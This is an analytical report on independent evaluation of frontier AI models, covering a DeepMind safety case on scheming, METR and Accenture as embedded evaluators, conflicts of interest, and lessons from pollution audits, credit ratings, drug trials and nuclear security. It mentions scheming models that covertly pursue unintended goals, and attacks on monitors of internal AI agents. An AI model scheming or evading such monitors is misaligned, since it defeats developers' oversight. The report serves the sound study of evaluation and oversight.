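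The safety case concerned scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both exceptional stealth and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind then used tests on substitute tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The safety case therefore depended on a capability estimate and on a threat model for deciding which capabilities mattered.

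The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, so that they wouldn't influence each other's first impressions. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for flaws, and criticised each other's findings. The team also listed ways in which a model used inside the company could lead to severe harm, then compared the list with DeepMind's threat model. Two members tried a formal method for weighing the evidence. They found the exercise helpful but its results of little direct use.

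Many of the gaps the reviewers found concerned the scope of the argument. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its release decision, or whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind also had not explained what would make the safety case out of date, although developers try to improve some of the abilities that the model was supposed to lack.

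The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They thought DeepMind had supported it with an intuitive analogy to human employees rather than evidence. They gave two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the first meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Because both were accidents, they are better evidence that great harm is possible without stealth than of what a scheming model could do.

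Better capability tests would not have closed these gaps. Separate capability and safeguard teams inside DeepMind might both have missed them too, if they shared the company's threat model. The review recommends that outsiders independently work out how harm could occur and compare the result with the developer's account. This would provide the second threat model that separate teams often lack, but it would not replace hands-on testing.

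### More access and more redactions

In the autumn of 2026, several companies promised to give outsiders much more access. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

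Three METR publications show how quickly the terms of its work changed that autumn. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that predated the October announcement. METR had the widest access of the three for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

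| Published | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days to test the model | It could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| 20 October | The internal Risk Report alone | It could veto the review or redact any part, but made no redactions |
| 5 November | The private Risk Report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews, over 11 weeks | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

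Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the embedded team's conclusions. The November assessment shows how much a company can still withhold without a veto. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

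Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". News outlets could report the main result, as Scripps News did in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but readers could not examine most of the reasoning behind it.

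The topic probably explains much of the secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Evidence about what speeds up a company's research is much more useful to its competitors. A capability estimate for a new model can depend on the same kind of secret, and details of how a red team broke the safeguards could help attackers, so outside evaluators may face heavy redactions on either assessment.

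METR's access in November also had limits unrelated to redactions. METR neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models, so it could not check whether better elicitation would have changed the results. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, although METR received more information than it had expected.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance that would help readers interpret such reviews. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, requires more private information and less trust in the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet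 feasible.

Giving evaluators more access also creates a security risk, because their own systems become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### One evaluator for both assessments

Accenture's work for Anthropic covers both assessments in a release review, those of a model's capabilities and of its safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which Anthropic published on 18 September, describes work that includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years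 to build capacity for this work.

METR also does both kinds of work, on a smaller scale. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Six months later, METR estimated the research ability of Mythos 5.1.

An evaluator who sees both the capability and safeguard assessments can notice mismatches between them. An outsider hired only to attack Claude Opus 4's filters, for example, might not have noticed that the two-day uplift trial tested a kind of use that the main safeguard analysis left out. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Anthropic says that knowledge of threats has helped the US and UK government institutes that test its models to evaluate both attacks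 and defences.

The same evaluator may also be reluctant to contradict its earlier finding, as a single team inside the company might be, especially if it would have to tell a client that its first report was wrong. METR's record shows no sign of this reluctance, but it is a poor test because METR measured a model's research ability and attacked systems that monitor agents, and those results could not easily contradict each other.

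Different staff within one evaluator could do the two assessments and then criticise each other's work, much as the DeepMind reviewers did with the two branches of the argument. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of both. With those precautions, having one outside organisation do both is more a strength than a conflict, since it keeps the threat model consistent and makes good use of scarce experts. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious conflict.

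### The rules on conflicts of interest

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full editorial control.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with employees.
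3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. They should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter allows redactions only to protect critical interests, but these include intellectual property, so its terms might have allowed many of the redactions in METR's November assessment. The second of its five conditions suggests dividing evaluators by area of risk, but none calls for one evaluator to estimate capabilities and another to test safeguards. The signatories include staff of METR, SecureBio and other organisations that would do the evaluating, so they know the work well but also have an interest in seeing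 it expand.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of more detailed terms. Under AEF-1, a developer may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest and complete a checklist, which covers, for instance, whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

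The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in a blog post on 28 November that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry, through wealthy donors and staff who move between evaluators and developers. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained that the standard runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and listed several loopholes in it.

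### Who pays, and who owns shares

METR tested Mythos 5.1 without payment. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, values this access at millions of dollars and argues that METR is therefore not financially independent. The market price probably overstates the benefit, since an evaluator cannot test a model without using it. But METR still depends on AI companies if it also needs free access for its other research.

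Accenture's arrangement involves far more money. Anthropic's share of the planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, whereas METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The letter's signatories would forbid any payment that depends on the findings, but a fixed fee can also influence an evaluator who hopes for another contract. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore alternatives urgently, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India has tested one.

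Shares in the developer create a more obvious conflict. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its equity, and its policy also excludes them as reviewers of Risk Reports. A stake held by a competitor is harder to classify. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that if Anthropic still owns that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI. A competitor might prefer a harsh assessment, so its stake could bias the evaluator against the developer rather than in its favor. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which panel members with ties to a competing drug or device may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

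An evaluator's donors can also own shares in the developers it reviews. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the grant-maker expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. This indirect link is much weaker than a fee from Anthropic, but readers would still benefit from knowing about it when they have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

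### Access, jobs and other business

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its goodwill. Gyges argues that METR can be candid once, but Anthropic can end its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Bak-Coleman similarly complains that AEF-1 does not address evaluators' hope of future access. The letter's protection against retaliation would help more if the company had to grant access for a fixed period.

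METR's experience so far is mildly reassuring. It published strong criticism of Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic still gave it much wider access from August. But METR agreed in both the May and November reviews that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat an embedded evaluator who concluded that it should withdraw a profitable model.

The prospect of a job can have a similar effect. According to Bak-Coleman, one member of the team behind METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still correctly answer "no" to the AEF-1 question about concurrent work for the company. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of the talks, which the question did not require. He also describes an evaluator who had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a report that covered the company. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats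 competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. These would shrink an already small pool of available experts. Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35 and doubts that it could keep track of a company with thousands of employees. A ban on anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would exclude some of the people best able to understand its systems. Requiring those people to disclose their past work and keeping them out of the final judgement would sacrifice less expertise.

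Friendships are harder to regulate. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Bak-Coleman considers AEF-1 too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are stricter on this point.

Accenture has a conflict of interest because it sells services that depend on Claude. TechInformed reported that the firm was training large numbers of its employees to use the model and developing joint products with Anthropic for banks, healthcare providers and governments. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it promised that Accenture's expertise in AI governance would help businesses use AI safely. If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards were weak, the finding would undermine services sold by Accenture, its parent company.

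This seems to conflict with the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company, although Accenture also has a large partnership with OpenAI, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator might. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. That may be true, but an adviser with no vote on the findings could provide the same knowledge.

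The conflict would be even worse if an evaluator sold Anthropic a filter and then tested it. The evaluator would profit from finding a danger that the filter could reduce, and then from reporting that the filter worked. It could therefore overestimate both the model's dangerous capabilities and the filter's effectiveness. An evaluator with no safeguards to sell could do both assessments without those incentives.

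### Whether companies act on the findings

Independent findings can improve release decisions only if someone acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, draws on 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

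Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each of these, they looked for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

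These figures measure only visible responses. If a company fixed a jailbreak without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, the study would count no response. An evaluator who privately reports a flaw before release may also get it fixed without publishing a finding. The share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower than 86%, though the study doesn't show by how much. However, a documented response might not have solved the problem.

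The definition would also exclude the clearest result of METR's work on Anthropic's reports, which was that Anthropic changed them. Better reports make later decisions easier to check, but they don't protect anyone from a model already in use. An outsider's finding that a model is more capable than the developer thought may be especially easy to leave unaddressed, because someone has to reopen a decision about which safeguards the model needs. A jailbreak reported by a red team gives the developer a specific weakness to fix.

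Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings, fix the problems and have someone verify the fixes, as in food, drug and transport safety. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would oversee AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. They also propose that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. Before any of these measures exist, a developer could start by publishing a reply to each serious finding that states whether it agrees, what it will change, and who will check the change.

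## Studies of reviewer independence in other fields

Few organisations evaluate frontier AI models, and nobody knows for certain which of their findings are right. This makes it hard to test whether evaluators would report differently if someone else chose or paid them. Other industries have many similar reviews to compare, and their reviewers' mistakes are usually discovered.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

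In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Gujarat already tried to prevent dishonest auditing by requiring auditors to be recertified every two years, limiting a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and letting the regulator decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about $480 for an audit that would cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile factory, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

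Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives. For two years they put a random half of 473 plants under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
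3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee ranged from about $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% were within it when the engineers measured again. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

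Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had violated the limits before.

Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases where they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where they were just over it. More honest reports would probably change AI developers' behaviour less, since they rarely face binding consequences for an adverse finding.

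### Which part of the package worked

Each of the four changes could have made the auditors more honest. Under random assignment, plants could not dismiss strict auditors, and auditors gained nothing from a reputation for leniency. The higher fee covered the cost of the measurements and gave auditors more to lose if the regulator disqualified them. The repeat visits made it riskier to invent readings, and the bonus rewarded accuracy directly.

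The experiment cannot separate these effects because every plant under the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, but they found weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately when engineers had recently checked their work.

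The researchers expected the parts of the reform to depend on each other. Auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent their readings if nobody made repeat visits, and a reputation for leniency would still bring them work if they were not randomly assigned. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. A proposal to assign AI evaluators at random therefore can't rely on the Gujarat result unless it also includes adequate pay and some way to check their work.

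Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an auditor with a client for more than a year when the auditor must first learn a lot about the client, as in financial accounting. An AI evaluator who has to learn a company's internal tools is in a similar position and would also need a longer assignment.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

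### Two departments in one credit-rating agency

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments of one of the three leading credit-rating agencies. Because both departments belonged to the same company, the study is the closest match to an AI developer with two internal teams. The agency rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt sold to investors in slices with different levels of risk. The ratings department dealt with the banks that created the CDOs, helped win their business and assigned the ratings. The surveillance department then monitored how the CDOs performed.

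Both departments used the same mathematical model but had some discretion over its inputs. The most important inputs were the quality of the underlying debts and the correlation between their defaults. If the debts are likely to default together, even the safest slice can lose money.

Griffin and Tang examined 355 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 2002 and 2007 that had a surveillance report within 180 days of the first rating. On average, the surveillance department assumed a correlation about 15% higher than the ratings department had. It rated the underlying debts at least one notch worse for 37% of the CDOs and at least one notch better for 10%. Its estimates of overall portfolio risk were about 5% higher.

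The surveillance department's assumptions were also somewhat better at predicting downgrades. The more it had raised the correlation, the further the agency later downgraded slices that had started with the top rating, AAA. But an average-sized change raised the odds of a worse downgrade by only about 9%. The departments' disagreement over the quality of the debts did not predict downgrades.

The surveillance department worked later, so it could have been responding to new information. Griffin and Tang tested several versions of this explanation and found that the differences remained for CDOs whose pools of debts were already complete or nearly complete when first rated, and for those issued before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. The surveillance analysts did not seem to have better resources either, since people in the industry generally believed that the ratings analysts had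 higher pay and more staff. The rating agencies admitted that their correlation assumptions had been too low, but said they had extrapolated from historical data and were not biased by conflicts of interest.

Later work supports the suspicion of bias but does not settle the question. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its main model justified. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades. This does not independently replicate the earlier study, because the researchers are the same and the two studies share some data. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies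 probably had more business at stake.

A second opinion inside the rating agency did not necessarily change its decisions. Griffin and Tang used the surveillance department's risk estimates to calculate that about one in five CDOs had an AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for that rating. They conclude that the agency seems to have ignored these warnings, but the check they describe shows only that it had not downgraded the slices before the first surveillance report.

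The surveillance department's review also came after investors had bought the CDOs. If Larch's developer had a second team check the capability estimate, the developer would need the results before the launch, and the team would need some power to delay the launch.

### Official budget forecasts and Chile's panels

Governments have a reason to forecast strong growth, because it lets them avoid unpopular tax rises and spending cuts. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with outcomes. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. If so, independent checks are most needed for the estimates with the least evidence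 behind them.

Countries subject to the euro area's deficit limit still made especially optimistic forecasts during booms. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with deficits above the limit of 3% of national income forecast that they would soon be below it. An AI capability threshold could similarly tempt whoever estimates a model's capabilities to place them below the threshold.

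Frankel recommends following Chile, which in 2000 gave independent experts responsibility for two of the estimates behind its budget. One panel estimates how far the economy is from its long-run trend, and the other estimates the medium-term price of copper, Chile's main export. A budget rule uses both estimates to limit the deficit the government may run. Elected politicians still decide how to tax and spend.

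Chile's official one-year-ahead forecasts were too pessimistic on average, underestimating growth by 0.8 percentage points and the budget balance by 1.4% of national income. But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for less than a third of that time. The average error in Chile's budget forecasts was larger than the average across all 33 countries, though in the safer direction. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa had pessimistic budget forecasts too, so Chile's panels are not the only possible explanation for its caution. The abstract of the published version says only that the panels "may have solved the problem".

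In Chile, two panels estimate different inputs to one decision, much as capability testers and red teams do. An AI developer could ask an outside panel to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist, then use those figures in both the capability and safeguard assessments. Frankel did not compare Chile's two panels with a single panel doing both jobs, so the case provides no evidence on whether dividing the work improved the estimates.

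Politicians can also manipulate an independent forecaster by controlling what it has to assume. Frankel gives the example of American politicians who passed tax cuts with expiry dates while openly planning to extend them. The Congressional Budget Office, which produces independent forecasts, then had to assume that the cuts would end. An AI developer could similarly ask an evaluator to assess a chatbot when the developer intends to sell an agent.

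### Who pays for drug trials

Drug companies often pay for the trials that determine whether doctors use their products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

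Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, with a plausible range from 1.17 to 1.37. If 60% of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though Cochrane rated the evidence for this as low quality.

The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a result, including the choice of question, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. An auditor who checked only whether an AI developer ran its tests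 correctly could miss the same kinds of bias.

Companies might also get better results because they pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. According to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials paid for solely by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Oostrom found that unpublished trials were an important part of the problem, and that registering trials in advance may help. AI developers could likewise register their tests and thresholds before seeing any results.

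The strongest challenge to Cochrane's result comes from a group that includes the Cochrane review's lead author. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined research on 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall. Studies that looked only at who paid found no exaggeration, but those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial found that such influence exaggerated a treatment's effect by 12% on average (plausible range 3% to 21%).

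Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but they say it needs confirmation. If the result holds, a developer's control over an evaluation may matter more than whether the developer pays for it. An AI evaluator who accepted a fixed fee but chose the tests and published freely could then be more reliable than an unpaid one whose access and report the developer controlled.

Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues describe a new database that may settle the question in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*. The database is meant to reduce the confounding and selective reporting in earlier research. A preliminary result presented at the Peer Review Congress, based on about a fifth of the trials, suggests that commercial funding exaggerates effects by about 10%.

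Involving outsiders in a company's own study may help a little. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with both industry and other funding. The second figure is still high, perhaps partly because companies tend to test drugs they expect to work and researchers tend to cite successes.

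### Judging one's own earlier work

A team can be reluctant to expose its own mistakes for reasons other than pay. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the closest medical evidence, which concerns researchers' attachment to their own theories, professions and colleagues. Some studies found that peer reviewers were biased against results that conflicted with their own views. But there are few such studies, their quality varies, and researchers have rarely replicated them.

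In the EXCEL trial, heart surgeons and cardiologists worked together to compare bypass surgery with stents, which cardiologists insert. After five years, more patients had died in the stent group, although the trial's main combined measure showed no difference. The draft paper played down the extra deaths, and the chair of the surgical committee resigned in protest. Involving both professions did not prevent the skewed draft, but it meant that someone had a reason to object. The stent manufacturer funded the trial, so professional loyalty may not have been the only cause of the skew.

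Cochrane doesn't let researchers who are reviewing evidence that includes their own studies decide whether to include those studies, extract data from them or judge their quality. They can help with the rest of the review. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, under which capability testers could help the red team but someone else would decide whether a jailbroken answer showed that the original capability estimate was too low.

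### When nobody can observe the outcome

The four main studies examined different kinds of independence, and their reviewers' errors became visible in different ways.

| Evidence | Independence from the client or sponsor | Separation between assessors | What can reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits (Duflo and colleagues) | Random assignment and central payment | Engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings | A second measurement, typically 10 days later |
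| CDO ratings (Griffin and Tang) | One department had less contact with clients, but the same employer | Two departments estimated the same quantities | Later downgrades and defaults |
| Budget forecasts (Frankel) | Chile's panels were independent of the government | Two panels estimated different quantities | Later growth and budget figures |
| Drug studies (Cochrane) | Some studies had no industry sponsor | Not examined | Other trials of the same drug |

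The Gujarat and drug studies mainly support independence from the client or sponsor. The study of CDO ratings is better evidence for separating assessors within a company, but the second department repeated the first one's work, whereas a red team does a different job from capability testers. The CDO study therefore supports getting a second capability estimate more than it supports giving capability and safeguard assessments to different teams. None of the four studies compared one team doing two different assessments with two teams doing one each.

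In all four fields, reviewers' errors eventually have measurable effects. Catastrophic misuse of AI is too rare to reveal errors this way. Suppose a developer estimates that each release like Larch adds 0.03 successful attacks a year, but the true figure is 0.06. An observer would need about 300 years of combined use, such as 30 models used for ten years each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. By then, about 18 attacks would have succeeded.

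AI evaluators can still check parts of each other's work without waiting for an attack. As in Gujarat, a second organisation could repeat a random fifth of the capability tests and jailbreak attempts without telling the first which ones. But accuracy would have to be rewarded differently, because a pollution reading has a true value that both organisations can measure with the same instruments, while an AI model may do more for a tester who is better at elicitation. If evaluators earned more for matching the second organisation's results, they would have a reason to stop once they had found what an average tester would. It would be better to reward any dangerous capability or jailbreak that someone else can reproduce, and to reduce the pay of evaluators who miss one that the second organisation finds with similar resources.

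Repeating tests cannot show whether the threat model is right about, for instance, how long attackers would persist. Frankel describes a similar difficulty with growth forecasts. Nobody can prove what an unbiased forecast would have been, so politicians can always blame a deficit on bad luck. But budget forecasters learn the actual growth rate a year later, and after many years a consistent bias becomes visible. Those who estimate how many people would misuse an AI model get much less feedback, which makes a second, independent estimate more valuable.

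## How nuclear security, banking and other fields divide the work

Guards at American nuclear power plants train for an armed assault, but none of those plants has ever suffered one. Like AI developers, the guards have few real attacks to learn from. Someone still has to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for and test whether the protection would hold. In the US, different organisations do these two jobs.

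### Who defines the attack on a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a "design basis threat", the attack that every plant must be able to withstand. It specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and the size of any vehicle bomb. Each plant's owner then writes a security plan, hires guards and builds barriers, and mock attacks test these defenses. The design basis threat corresponds to an AI developer's threat model, and the mock attacks correspond to safeguard validation.

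The design basis threat is weaker than the worst attack the NRC can imagine. Since 1967, US rules have not required plants to defend against an "enemy of the United States", an exemption written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind. The design basis threat therefore combines judgements about what attackers could do and what a private company should have to stop.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated how the NRC revised the definition after the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes a generally logical process, in which trained staff used intelligence reports to decide which weapons and tactics to include. But in January 2003, while still analysing the intelligence, the same staff sent the industry a draft and collected its comments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents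 plant owners, objected to several parts of the draft.

| Part of the attack | The industry's objection | What the NRC's staff then recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | The smaller size that the industry had proposed | Accepted the staff's recommendation |
| Weapons | Defending against one of them would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first | Removed several weapons | Removed two more |
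| Violent insider | Equipment would cost each site $2 million to $8 million, and extra staff $5 million a year | Kept the insider | Kept the insider, but allowed plants to reduce the risk by screening and monitoring employees |

GAO found that NRC staff had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. It did not show that industry pressure had caused these changes, and NRC officials told GAO that they came from further analysis. The commissioners' changes are harder to attribute to analysis. The staff had reported that one of the two weapons was found in caches inside the US and that the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners had no agreed criteria for what private guards could reasonably be expected to stop, and they gave different reasons for their votes.

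Cost is a legitimate reason not to make a plant defend against a weapon, but it doesn't make terrorists less likely to use that weapon. Once the NRC removes a weapon from the definition, nobody tests the guards against it, and the remaining risk is easy to forget. Larch's developer could make the same mistake by dropping skilled biologists from its threat model because no filter would stop them. It would do better to keep them in the estimate and have the risk owner formally accept or reject the risk they pose.

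Comparing the NRC's definition with the Department of Energy's (DOE) helps show how much the NRC relied on judgement. The DOE has its own design basis threat for facilities that terrorists might sabotage to release radiation. The two agencies used similar intelligence to decide the number of attackers, and gave GAO similar analyses of vehicle bombs. But the DOE included weapons that the NRC had left out, and its requirements were generally stricter. Someone who made this comparison would know which of the NRC's choices to question, even without access to better intelligence.

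GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners write down their criteria. The NRC objected that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, but it changed how it handles comments. According to GAO's follow-up record, the threat staff now give senior managers an initial assessment before taking on any responsibility for feedback, which another branch evaluates first. An AI developer could do the same with little extra work by having its threat-model experts finish a draft before the safeguards team tells them which attackers the filters can stop.

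### What the mock attacks could find

In these "force-on-force" exercises, mock attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material. They may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. A plant can therefore pass every exercise and still be vulnerable to a larger or better-armed group. When GAO reported, the NRC had recently approved harder exercises, but only for plants that volunteered after clearly defeating the first two mock attacks.

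The exercises still found serious weaknesses within those limits. At one plant that GAO visited, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and may have reached their targets in two. In two of the exercises, guards left their outer posts once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat contained, and so stopped covering a breach in the perimeter. A real attacking force could have been larger. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over six months, and the plant passed a second inspection.

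GAO also noticed that an exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so if the outer defences held, the NRC learned nothing about the inner ones. The Nuclear Energy Institute itself suggested letting the attackers continue through each layer. AI red teams can do this more easily by switching off Larch's filters one at a time and attacking the remaining defences.

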